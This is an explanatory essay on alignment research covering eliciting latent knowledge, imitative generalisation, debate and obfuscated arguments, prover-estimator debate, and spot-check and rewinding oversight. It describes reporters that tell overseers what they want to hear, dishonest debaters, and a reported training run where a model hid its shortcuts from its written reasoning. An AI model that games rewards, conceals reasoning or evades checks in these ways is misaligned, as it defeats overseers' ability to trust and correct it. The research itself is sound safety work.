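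How large a penalty people can tolerate depends on whether it compounds. Suppose they start with 99 times the resources of an unaligned AI. If aligned AI achieves only half as much with each dollar, they are still ahead by 49.5 to 1. But if the penalty slows the growth of their resources to 15% a year while the unaligned AI's grow by 20%, the AI catches up in about 108 years. If the AI's resources grow by 50% a year, it catches up in about 17. The defences have to work before then and keep working as the AI gets stronger.

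They may have to work much sooner if attacking is easier than defending. A commenter on Christiano's essay thought that, with current technology, a group using AI to destroy humanity would have a high chance of success with 0.25% of the world's resources. On that view, a lead of 99 to 1 provides little protection unless people use it to change the balance between attack and defence. But Christiano noted that AI is vulnerable too, because it depends on complex infrastructure that others could attack.

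A lead can also vanish quickly if someone steals the leading model or discovers a much cheaper way to train one. And the leader has to use some of its computers to build defences that benefit everyone, including its competitors, when it could use them to stay ahead. The case for asking less than the full standard is most convincing if the leader can build the important defences quickly and others will adopt them.

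### Could good values lose anyway?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that even AI that met the full standard might not protect what people care about. He imagines that alignment brought no disadvantage, so anyone could direct AI towards any goal equally well. Strategy-stealing would then work against a paperclip maximiser, which gathers resources to use later.

But some goals don't involve saving anything for later. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that only want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, they might burn all of it to travel to the next one 1% faster, which would save about ten million years on a journey of a billion years. Agents that wanted the galaxy for something else, even the paperclip maximiser, would be at a disadvantage, because copying this strategy would destroy what they came for.

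Carlsmith distinguishes the locusts' case from wasteful competition that everyone would like to end. Two countries in an arms race might both prefer smaller arsenals, so they have a reason to make a deal. Locusts don't have that reason, because they enjoy the consumption a deal would prevent.

He also gives less exotic examples. People with good values may refuse to lie or steal, or have to protect human bodies that their rivals don't need. They may also stop to consider whether a plan would cause great suffering, while a less reflective competitor goes ahead. Perfectly aligned AI would inherit these disadvantages from its users.

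The obvious solution is to prevent locust-like agents from arising or becoming powerful. This could require limits on reproduction, space travel or new technology, and Carlsmith finds the amount of control needed frightening. Such control could lead to tyranny, or to a world that stops learning. He still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control. If he is right, people will need to coordinate even if alignment research succeeds completely.

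The size of the problem depends partly on whether the physics of space favors defenders. One commenter thought there was about an 80% chance that it does, and estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith points out that locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, so they might be conscious and their world might not be worthless. He still considers it plausible that unrestrained competition would be very bad.

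None of this is a reason to accept a less competitive alignment method, because falling short of the standard would add another disadvantage to the ones Carlsmith describes.

### Questions of fact behind the disagreement

Several disputes about values would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, but people's views on amplification and debate depend mostly on questions that evidence could help to answer:

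- How much does a model know that its overseer can't find out? If the answer is very little, there may be no need to settle for less than the full standard.
- Can an honest debater expose a bad argument with the computing power it has? The safety case for the sealed datacentre depends on this as much as the more ambitious hopes for debate do.
- How much capability, money and time does alignment cost? A small cost makes rules easier to enforce and a lead easier to keep.
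- Can inspectors find a dangerous model before it acts? Without that, a majority that is willing to stop a minority may not get the chance.
- Can a model that is safe enough to use speed up alignment research by more than it speeds up the development of its successors? If it can't, the safety case may expire before anyone has a replacement.
- Is it easier to attack or to defend with advanced AI? If attacking is much easier, even a small number of unaligned systems could do enormous damage, whether or not aligned AI is just as capable.

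## Can the overseer get at what training has put into the model?

An overseer could learn much more from a model if developers knew how to train it to report what it knows, even when they can't check the report. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano then led, named this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with a story about a diamond.

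### The vault and the camera

The diamond sits in a vault whose sensors and machinery are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI operates them. The AI's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

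People can't follow most of the action sequences, so they judge by the video. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond but leaves a convincing picture in front of the camera gets the same rating as one that stops the thief. More cameras would help until the search found a plan that fooled all of them.

The predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere, though, or it couldn't have predicted that the camera would keep showing a diamond. The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions in English. They want to ask it whether the diamond is still in the room. If it answers "no", they can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

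With an honest reporter, people would only need to ask simple questions about the future a plan leads to. In the port example, they wouldn't need to know why the land will become valuable, only whether, five years later, they are safe and really control what the records say they own. Christiano and colleagues hope that plain facts like these would be enough to score plans, for example by whether they keep people safe, preserve their options and leave later decisions to them.

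### Two reporters with the same score

The developers can train the reporter only on videos they understand. They might let a weak AI run the vault for a while, so that any tampering is clumsy enough for people to spot, and hope that a reporter trained on these cases will also answer honestly in harder ones.

To see what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables linked by arrows that show which depend on which. A person's net might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "abroad". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space, and none for where the diamond is.

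The developers want the reporter to be a direct translator, which finds the diamond among the predictor's points in space and reports where it is. But training could instead produce a human simulator, which takes only the actions and videos from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe. The human simulator is a form of the instrumental policy.

Suppose training includes the first three cases below, and the fourth comes up later:

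| What happens | What the camera shows | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photograph over the lens | A photograph with a visible edge | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and corrupts the camera's memory | The diamond | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

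With perfect labels, both reporters get a perfect score in training, so nothing in the data favours the honest reporter. Any labelling mistakes would favour the human simulator, as in the ice cream example.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real networks reason in messier ways than a Bayes net. But they want a method that works whatever training puts inside the predictor, so it has to work in this simple case too. They also suspect that the messiness would make honesty harder to train.

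### What if people understood more?

The developers need videos that would fool an ordinary viewer but whose true labels they know. They could ask a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the video. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person might think of, but the operator and the viewer each think of only three. If the operator exploits a flaw the viewer hasn't thought of, the viewer sees nothing wrong. A human simulator that imitates this viewer gives the wrong answer and loses points.

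A better human simulator would imitate a viewer patient enough to check all 100 flaws. It would catch every attack a human operator could devise, so it would again score perfectly, but it would miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that nobody knows.

Amplification and debate might help here, because AI assistants could teach people about transistors. The operator could then stage that attack too and label it correctly. Christiano and colleagues generously assume that these assistants can do research and that they describe the results as honestly as their abilities and resources allow.

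Even so, they offer the counterexample that gradient descent may be more efficient than science. Gradient descent is the usual way to train a network, repeatedly adjusting its weights in whatever direction reduces its errors. By "science" they mean everything people do to improve their understanding, including reading, arguing and running experiments. Gradient descent keeps changes that improve predictions, whether or not anyone understands them, while people mostly keep changes they understand. There is no particular reason to expect both processes to acquire the same knowledge for the same effort.

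"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers it plausible that assistants able to teach people everything the vault's AI has learned "can only be trained using much more total computation than the original SmartVault AI". Its example is a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train.

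Suppose the predictor costs 10 million dollars to train, and assistants who could explain it fully would cost 500 million. Developers who can spend 11 million will get only part of the explanation. A human simulator that reasons like the best-informed person their budget can produce will pass every test they can set, but it will miss any attack that depends on the unexplained part.

This objection is about the resources required, and it leaves open whether people with unlimited resources could learn everything the predictor knows. One reader was surprised that the report had no deeper objection to debate and amplification, and thought it strange to worry about competitiveness while guarding a diamond. The diamond's owner might be happy to wait for a slower and safer system, but people competing with an unaligned AI for land and factories may not have that choice.

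The argument also concerns the worst case. Christiano and colleagues play a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which it would fail. Their counterexample therefore shows that amplification and debate aren't guaranteed to work and remain competitive for everything gradient descent might learn. It doesn't show whether or how often they would fail on the networks companies actually train.

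They focus on the worst case because a method that works for human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, before anyone could replace it. Optimists they had spoken to hoped either that honesty on easy questions would carry over to hard ones, or that AI trained by methods like debate would solve the problem before it became serious. The sealed datacentre relies on the second hope. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

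### Searching for something people can understand

If science is too slow, people might let an optimiser search for the knowledge they lack, as long as it looks only for knowledge they can use. Christiano proposed this in 2020, and Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains it using photographs of dogs as an example.

Suppose that every husky in a set of labelled photographs is standing on snow. A network might learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky", and then fail on huskies standing on grass. A person would find it much more plausible that the word refers to a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Imitative generalisation uses this human sense of what is plausible. It searches for the instructions z that maximise

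log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where Prior(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions and P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person following them would give photograph x its actual label y. The sum covers all the labelled photographs.

If the snow rule and the wolf rule fit those photographs equally well, the sums are equal and the choice depends on the prior. A person who finds the wolf rule 1,000 times more plausible gives it an advantage of log 1,000, or about 6.9. People then use the winning instructions to label some of the new photographs, and a network learns to label the rest. The network only has to imitate people on photographs like the ones they labeled, because people have already decided how to extend the rule from snow to grass.

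For the vault, z would be whatever additions to people's understanding of the world best helped them predict the videos. It might be as long as a library, so Christiano suggested that debaters could quote the relevant lines and nobody would have to read it all. He proposed this technique a month after writing about inaccessible information, and thought at the time that it could potentially solve that problem. Barnes discussed the technique as an addition to debate in an interview with Filan (2021).

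Overseers can't yet get at what training has put into the model. Searching for a text that captures this knowledge would have to be almost as easy as training a network directly to be competitive. It looks harder, because gradient descent can't adjust a text as smoothly as it adjusts weights. Some knowledge may also be nearly impossible to write down. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling photographs from written instructions, which would have to explain how to detect an edge from the brightness of individual pixels.

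It would be much easier to give that person a network with notes attached, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". But the notes could be wrong. If a snow detector has the note "husky detector", the labels on the training photographs are still correct. Barnes hopes people would find such a note implausible when they saw the detector fire without any sign of ears, a tail or fur. She is unsure what notes would let a person use everything a network has learned.

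Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that all of this can be solved, and find another obstacle, which they call ontology mismatch. The best picture of the world for predicting the videos may contain nothing that obviously corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict every pixel and still not know how to answer the question about the diamond. The mismatch might be a matter of scale, as with the room simulated atom by atom. They worry more about a network whose computations don't resemble anything a person would call a concept. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, calls learning to map between the network's model of the world and a person's the core difficulty.

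### Debaters who can look inside

People can also examine the network itself. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us their code, along with a program that turns it into video. Discovering that code might have taken us tens of thousands of years, but once we had it, we might need only a few years to work out which parts were people and tables, because the right answer could "click into place".

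Debaters who can read the predictor's activations might do this much faster, which is why Christiano included shared activations among the practical routes to universality. Suppose Alice says the diamond is safe. Bob points to a variable in the predictor and says it represents whether the diamond is in the room, and that its value is "no".

The judge now has to decide whether Bob has translated the variable correctly. Alice might claim that a different variable, whose value is "yes", represents whether the diamond is in the room, when it actually represents whether a viewer would believe that it is. The two variables agree in every video that people can label, so the judge can't use past cases to settle the dispute. Access to the activations gives the debaters more evidence, but the judge still needs a way to recognise the right translation. Christiano and colleagues want a procedure that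 would work for any network, at least with enough time, but they don't have one.

The debaters must also have access to the right part of the system. If a separate planner chooses the actions, the planner might represent the reason a plan works while the predictor does not. One reader suggested that the reporter answer with a video of the vault from another angle, but the reply was that the predictor could learn to deceive in a way that no available view would reveal.

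### Making the wrong reporter more expensive

If the data can't separate the two reporters, developers could penalise the human simulator for how it works. The simulator has to contain a model of a whole person, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary, so a penalty on complexity might favour honesty. But the dictionary grows with the predictor and the model of a person doesn't, so the human simulator is simpler when the predictor is large enough.

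A penalty on computing time has a similar problem, but Christiano and colleagues found it more promising. The direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, and that advantage may grow as predictors get larger. But it is difficult to find training questions hard enough for the advantage to matter.

Developers could also penalise a reporter for relying on the later stages of the predictor's computation. Suppose a thief leaves behind a fake screen, which tears a week later. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the thief took the diamond, while the human simulator also needs the predictor to compute whether a viewer will notice the tear. But a third kind of reporter could answer "safe" once the predictor had computed either that the diamond was safe or that nobody would ever notice the theft. It would answer early but be wrong about the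 unnoticed thefts, which are the ones that matter.

Developers could also penalise a reporting model for working with many different predictors. A model that translates what one predictor knows should work only with that predictor, just as a dictionary works for only one language. The human simulator needs only a predicted video, so it should work with many predictors and be penalised. But it could avoid the penalty by checking which predictor it was connected to and giving nonsense answers for all but the right one.

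Comparing answers across many videos might work better. If two videos are almost identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where people can see it, people have reason to be suspicious. A dishonest reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across an enormous number of possible comparisons, which might take more computation than answering truthfully. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, but they don't know whether it would always be easy to find. After going through these ideas, they were no longer sure whether ELK had a fundamental difficulty or only a series of technical ones.

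### From explanations to estimates

ARC's later research on heuristic arguments, which includes the estimators described earlier, might make a translator unnecessary. In the training videos, the camera shows a diamond because one is there, but after a successful theft it shows a diamond for some other reason. A tool that could detect whether an output looks good for the usual reason would let people reject the plan without knowing what had gone wrong. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. To build such a tool, researchers need a precise account of what counts as an explanation of a network's behaviour, and a way to find such explanations.

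In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. Sampling means running the network on random inputs and counting the outcomes, and it works badly for rare disasters. If a model fails once in a billion inputs, a million tests have only about a one in a thousand chance of revealing a failure. Someone who understood how the network produced its outputs might be able to estimate that risk without seeing a failure.

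*Low probability estimation*, a talk on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) experiments with this problem, reports that methods that look inside the network beat simple sampling. The team has since moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights. Its conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that exploits the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. ARC has also developed fairly general methods that compete with sampling on several kinds of random problem, and has started a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks.

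According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the finished tools would describe the algorithms inside a model as training forms them and flag deception. Developers could then train the model until its estimated rate of catastrophe was acceptably small, at a manageable extra cost. That would largely meet the competitiveness standard. But a network with random weights has learned nothing, so success with such networks doesn't yet show whether these methods would find a port forecast or a stolen diamond in a trained model.

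### What happened when training put pressure on written reasoning

A training run at Google provides some evidence about how models respond when training puts pressure on their reports. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's safety work on the model. As part of that work, Google estimated how training affects written reasoning by analysing a small run it had already carried out, which did not lead to a production model.

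Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, cheating-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, every 1,000 at the start became 1,260 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned fell only from 888 to about 801. In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change.

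That pressure evidently made the reports more pleasing without making the behaviour better. The model may have learned to avoid certain words because they lowered its reward, without deciding to hide anything. The experiment also didn't test ELK, since nobody was training a reporter to answer questions. Even at the end, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts.

The result is worrying for an overseer. Google could identify the shortcuts without relying on what the model wrote about them, but people can't do that in the hard cases ELK is about. There, they would see only the 61% fall in talk of cheating and might mistake it for an improvement.

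Written reasoning isn't always reliable even when developers leave it out of the scoring. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. Training may also give a model knowledge that it never needs to write down, like the programmer's feeling that some code will be hard to maintain. To draw out that knowledge, developers would have to ask the model questions and reward some answers over others, which again gives it an incentive to say what they want to hear.

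## Can an honest debater afford to expose a false argument?

Debate gives an honest debater a reason to look for flaws in the other side's argument, but looking takes computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice keeps Bob's job manageable by writing out every step in a form that a person can judge. She can't do that for an argument with a trillion steps, so the debaters have to explore it without writing it all down. A dishonest debater may be able to build such an argument much faster than anyone can find the mistake in it.

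### What defeated the honest side

Irving and others had raised this worry in theory years before Barnes and Christiano encountered it in practice in 2020. They were continuing the previous year's physics debates, in which one person argued for the right answer, another for a wrong one, and a judge picked the winner. The questions were about things like icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The judges were supposed to reason well but not know the physics. Many of the workers first hired online were not attentive enough, so the team kept only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

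Dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win, so the team kept changing the rules. To stop debaters from dodging, the team made each side state a set of claims, then focused the debate on one disputed claim at a time. Some debaters made claims that were all true but gave a false impression together, so the new rules let the other side dispute whether the claims supported the answer. Debaters lost a small part of their score if they chose the next claim, which kept the debate from repeating itself. Nobody can save a copy of a person for cross-examination, so a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate answered the questions.

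One tactic still worked after all of this. The dishonest debater would support the wrong answer with many plausible claims, only a few of them false. The honest debater knew the answer was wrong but couldn't tell which claims were false, and often the dishonest debater couldn't either. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, people could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. These were the obfuscated arguments that lowered their hopes for debate.

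Honest arguments didn't look much better. One had about 30 claims with less than half of it laid out. On the claims simple enough to judge, the largest disagreement between the two sides was over whether something was 96% or almost 100% certain. The judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side, which is hard for someone who doesn't know physics.

These trials were small, and Barnes said the team had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. They show that a clever person can use the tactic on hard physics questions, but not how often it would work elsewhere.

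### One false claim in a thousand

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with 1,000 claims that together imply it. Of these, 999 are true and one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob knows the answer is wrong because he has a quick and reliable way of finding the right one. If he has to pick one claim to attack in each debate, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. He would need about 3,000 debates to have a 95% chance of picking it at least once.

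Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is to build this argument. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe from formal logic. To defend a false statement F, Alice picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and if A is true, the second is false because F is false. Bob can't tell which is false without finding out whether A is true. When he picks one, Alice splits it the same way using another uncertain statement. After ten splits, the full argument contains 1,024 claims. Exactly one is false, and each looks equally likely to be the false one. Alice only has to write the few that come up in the debate.

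Alice looks for a relevant claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues for that claim, then repeats the process. Eventually she either defends something true or collects enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a company published as a challenge to codebreakers. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but in 2020 nobody could find its factors. Alice says it has no prime factors below a certain size and none above it. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to say which. A judge might learn to distrust this trick because searching for factors is obviously hard, but the physics arguments contained no similar sign that a judge should distrust them.

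No simple change to the rules solves the problem. If Bob loses whenever he can't name the false claim, Alice can win with false answers, and training will teach both debaters to argue as she does, which makes the system unsafe. Making Alice lose whenever Bob insists there must be a mistake somewhere stops false answers from winning, but it also stops true answers that need long arguments. The system would then be safe but uncompetitive, because a model trained under this rule would learn to avoid such answers, while an unaligned model could still act on them.

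An honest Alice may well know that she would notice any mistake in her argument, but she also has to convince the judge of this. Her reason might be that she has solved hundreds of similar problems and this approach feels clean. A judge who hasn't solved any can't check that.

Amplification has the same problem. Barnes explained that its equivalent of an obfuscated argument is splitting a question into subquestions the model can't answer. The resulting tree of subquestions gives the wrong answer, and the overseer may be unable to tell it from a good tree that gives the right one without unpacking both completely.

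### Testing whether Alice really knows

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post by the doubly-efficient debate researchers, explains how debaters could save work by exploring only part of a long argument. Suppose a model takes a million steps, and each would take another million to explain to a person. If Alice writes out only the model's steps and then explains the one that Bob disputes, she writes two million steps instead of a trillion. But this works only if Bob knows which step to dispute.

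The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer that type of question. In the factoring example, he could choose two primes, give their product to a fresh copy of Alice, and ask whether the product has a factor in a certain range. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes. If the copy gets it wrong, he has shown that Alice claims knowledge she doesn't have.

For some problems, Bob can't set such a test without solving a hard problem himself. For example, he might have to find an input that makes a cryptographic hash function, a program designed to scramble data irreversibly, produce a particular output. A reader also pointed out that the fresh copy could say it didn't know. Bob would then have to show that his question was about as hard as the one in the debate, and one of the researchers replied that they didn't know how to define "about as hard" precisely. They were already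 working on a different protocol.

### Letting Bob say he isn't sure

In that protocol, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call Alice the prover and Bob the estimator. (They posted a first version in June 2025 and corrected an error in its main theorem in July 2026.) The debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the claim at issue is true. Alice gets a small reward if her answer matches one drawn at random using Bob's probability.
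2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A computer draws a set of true-or-false answers from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply about the original claim. Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities are inconsistent with his earlier one in the direction she named, and loses if they are inconsistent in the other direction. Whatever she gains, Bob loses.
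5. Alice picks one subclaim and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 on it, for higher stakes. In the last round, a person judges whether the remaining claim is true, and Alice gains if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she named.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose Alice presents all 1,000 claims at once and a person then judges the one she picks. Bob says that her answer is false and that exactly one of the claims is false, but he doesn't know which, so he gives each claim a 99.9% chance of being true. Alice must then bet against one of those probabilities. If she picks a claim and says 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so on average she gains nothing. Saying it is too high doesn't help her either, so Bob can expose the false answer without finding the false claim.

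Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for any strategy Alice uses. There is always a Bob who needs little more computing power than Alice and whose probabilities she can't, on average, tell from the truth, so she has nothing to bet on. If training reaches the right kind of equilibrium and the other conditions of the theorem hold, Alice answers nearly every question correctly. Developers could also check her average score, because a score below a known threshold would mean that training had failed.

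The theorem has important limits. Bob's computing needs grow with q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 10 billion for ten, so a real debate would have to split claims into small groups over many rounds. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure it uses to construct him needs the right answers at every step, so nobody could run it on the questions debate is meant for, and training would have to find him another way. This Bob can also use everything Alice can compute. If Alice is a much stronger model than Bob, she may see errors in his probabilities that he can't.

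### When true arguments lose too

Now suppose that all 1,000 claims are true and Alice knows it. A dishonest Bob can give the same probabilities as before. Alice picks any claim and says that 99.9% is too low, the judge agrees, and she gains 0.001 points. Bob loses only that much for getting the main question completely wrong. Training would have to detect that difference among all the other things that affect the debaters' scores.

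Alice does much better if her conclusion needs only 751 of the 1,000 claims. To call the conclusion false, Bob has to say that at least 250 claims are false, so he has to give at least one claim a probability of 75% or less. Alice picks that claim and gains at least 0.25.

These arguments differ in stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. ρ is 1,000 in the first argument and 4 in the second. Li and colleagues' later protocol also limits this sensitivity.

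Splitting the first argument into stages doesn't help. When a claim is true only if both its parts are true, ρ is 2, and over ten stages it compounds to 2^10 = 1,024. An honest Alice can count on a score of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of stages, so a high ρ leaves very little signal for training.

Debate therefore needs stable arguments to be useful, but its safety doesn't depend on them. If an argument is unstable, a good enough Bob can still stop Alice from being rewarded for a false conclusion, but developers can no longer reward her for a true one. However, Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, and training gives her a reason to look for it. For example, a model that writes software could supply a large set of tests. No single test proves that the code works, but together they make it likely, even if a few are badly designed. If the model instead writes one enormous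 function whose bugs nobody can locate, Bob can simply doubt that it works.

Mathematical proofs fail the condition because a single wrong step can ruin them, and so does the claim that a program has no security holes. A conclusion can also be unstable because it depends on a close comparison, so that a tiny change in one estimate reverses it. In a discussion of the protocol, one participant gave the example of whether the largest person alive is a man. The answer is probably yes if a random man is larger than a random woman slightly more than half the time, and probably no if he is larger slightly less than half the time.

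Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that debaters could hand mathematical claims to a proof checker such as Lean and debate only the rest. This seems reasonable for proofs, since a computer can check every step of even a long one. A proof checker doesn't help with a plan whose thousand steps all depend on human judgment.

Barnes was impressed by the theory but didn't think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. She had always seen the problem as how to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones. In her view, developers could already stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the new protocol didn't solve her original physics examples. She acknowledged that the honest debaters in her trials might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

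### Doing without an honest opponent

Prover-estimator debate still needs Bob to play well. For robust procedures, Chen and colleagues propose spot checks that need no second debater. A procedure is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human judgments it uses are wrong.

For example, suppose a procedure uses 1,000 human judgments and is 5% robust. The AI predicts all of the judgments and reports the result. If it combined its predictions correctly but the result is false, more than 50 of the predictions must be wrong. A person who doesn't know where the errors are can check predictions at random. Checking 40 leaves at most a 13% chance of missing all the errors, and checking 90 leaves at most a 1% chance.

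The AI must not be able to change its predictions after learning which ones the person will check. The questions in a procedure often depend on earlier answers, so an early false answer could lead to convenient questions later. Chen and colleagues therefore make the AI commit to a record of the questions and answers, using a kind of checksum. The AI must also prove that each question follows correctly from what came before.

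Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan that no method of this type can work for every procedure. Roughly, if one wrong judgment among the thousand would reverse the result, and the judgments follow no pattern, a person has to check them all. This is the same problem as the obfuscated argument, except that it arises without an opposing debater.

There is an exception if the judgments follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point, so a single check will usually reveal a mistake. Chen and colleagues suggest encoding a database this way, but human judgment probably doesn't have such a simple structure.

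They also suggest making procedures robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against random slips but doesn't necessarily raise ε. If a conclusion requires all of 1,000 claims to be true and 25 people judge each one, 13 wrong answers about the same claim can still reverse the result. That is 13 of 25,000 answers, or about 0.05%, which is less than the 0.1% (one in 1,000) needed when one person judges each claim. Raising ε requires a conclusion that depends less on any one claim.

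Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make checks like these more efficient by using developers' control of the computer the model runs on. Once the model has settled on its full record, developers can save its state, ask about one entry, restore the saved state and ask about another. The model doesn't remember the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit that question. Cross-examination uses a similar trick. Rewinding fails if the model can leave itself notes somewhere that the developers don't reset.

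Rewinding also removes the need for cryptography, which Chen and colleagues' most efficient method for robust procedures relies on. Cryptography rests on the assumption that certain problems are too hard to solve. Guan and colleagues question whether oversight should depend on such assumptions when they are under increasing scrutiny because of AI.

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on handwritten digits, using a classifier that sees only six pixels at a time, like the judge in the 2018 debate experiment. Their procedure shows the classifier many random sets of six pixels from one image and checks whether most of its guesses are a particular digit. The verifier consulted the classifier a median of about 76 times, and this number hardly changed as the procedure grew from 256 sets to 2^26, or about 67 million. The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion.

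The number stayed so low because the procedure was extremely robust. Typically, about 31% of the classifier's answers would have had to change to reverse the result. If ε is that fraction, the verifier needs enough spot checks, t, to make (1 − ε)^t smaller than 2^−41. With ε at 0.31, t is about 77. With ε at 0.01, it would be about 2,800, and at 0.001, about 28,000. The number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the procedure, so even 28,000 could still save a lot of work when the procedure uses millions of judgments. But 2,800 checks would already be too many for an argument of 1,000 claims, because the verifier could check every claim with less work.

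Guan and colleagues call the test a proof of concept. They chose 50 images for which the procedure was already robust, and nobody tried to pick misleading pixels, as the dishonest player did in 2018. For a simple majority vote, the verifier could have estimated the result just as well by sampling about 76 sets of pixels without a prover. The protocol becomes useful when a procedure processes the answers in a more complicated way or uses them to decide what to ask next, but the test included no such procedure. The prover also took about 60 times as long as running the largest procedures directly would have taken.

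### Which knowledge has sturdy arguments?

Short arguments don't have to be stable. The bicycle maker's decision depended on a single clause in one customer's contract, but Bob could find the clause and the judge could read it. Stability and robustness matter when an argument is too long for the debaters to search.

Some long arguments have both properties. Examples include reviews of a large scientific literature and arguments about many historical and legal questions on which a lot of separate evidence supports the same conclusion. The evidence does have to be separate. If 60 studies of a drug all rely on the same faulty set of patient records, one mistake can overturn all of them, and a judge who looks at the studies one at a time may not notice.

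Plans are harder to defend, because a plan with many steps often fails if any one of them does. People can sometimes make a plan sturdier, as engineers do when they design a bridge to stay up even if several bolts break. But the extra bolts cost money, and an unaligned AI that is confident in its calculations can leave them out. People who need an argument they can check can't, which would put them at a competitive disadvantage even if the theory worked perfectly.

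The forecast about the port raises a different difficulty. It might rest on thousands of weak signals in the shipping records, so it could be very stable in the sense that dropping a few would hardly change it. But the theorem also requires Alice to know whether each of her subclaims is true, and a person to be able to judge the simplest ones. A person can check how long ships waited at the port last March. But the network learned how much weight to give that fact from a great many examples, and there may be no simpler claims that justify that weight. Christiano gives the example of a model that has learned to translate between two languages without ever seeing a translation.

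These protocols therefore probably can't reach all of the unaligned model's most valuable knowledge. Knowledge that is easy to justify is often easy for competitors to discover too, so a model's biggest advantages may come from fragile plans and learned judgments. But some well-supported conclusions are valuable because nobody has had time to gather the evidence. A model that could read every study of a disease and defend its conclusions in a stable debate would be very valuable. People can also test some plans on a small scale instead of relying entirely on arguments.

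Nobody has measured how often obfuscated arguments arise when models debate questions that matter, so we don't know how much would remain out of reach. Barnes thinks they may be rare, since her recipe might not work for every false claim. Another researcher in the same discussion thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wants trials with well-trained judges who study each debate closely, and would count debate as a success only if the judges reached the right answer very reliably.

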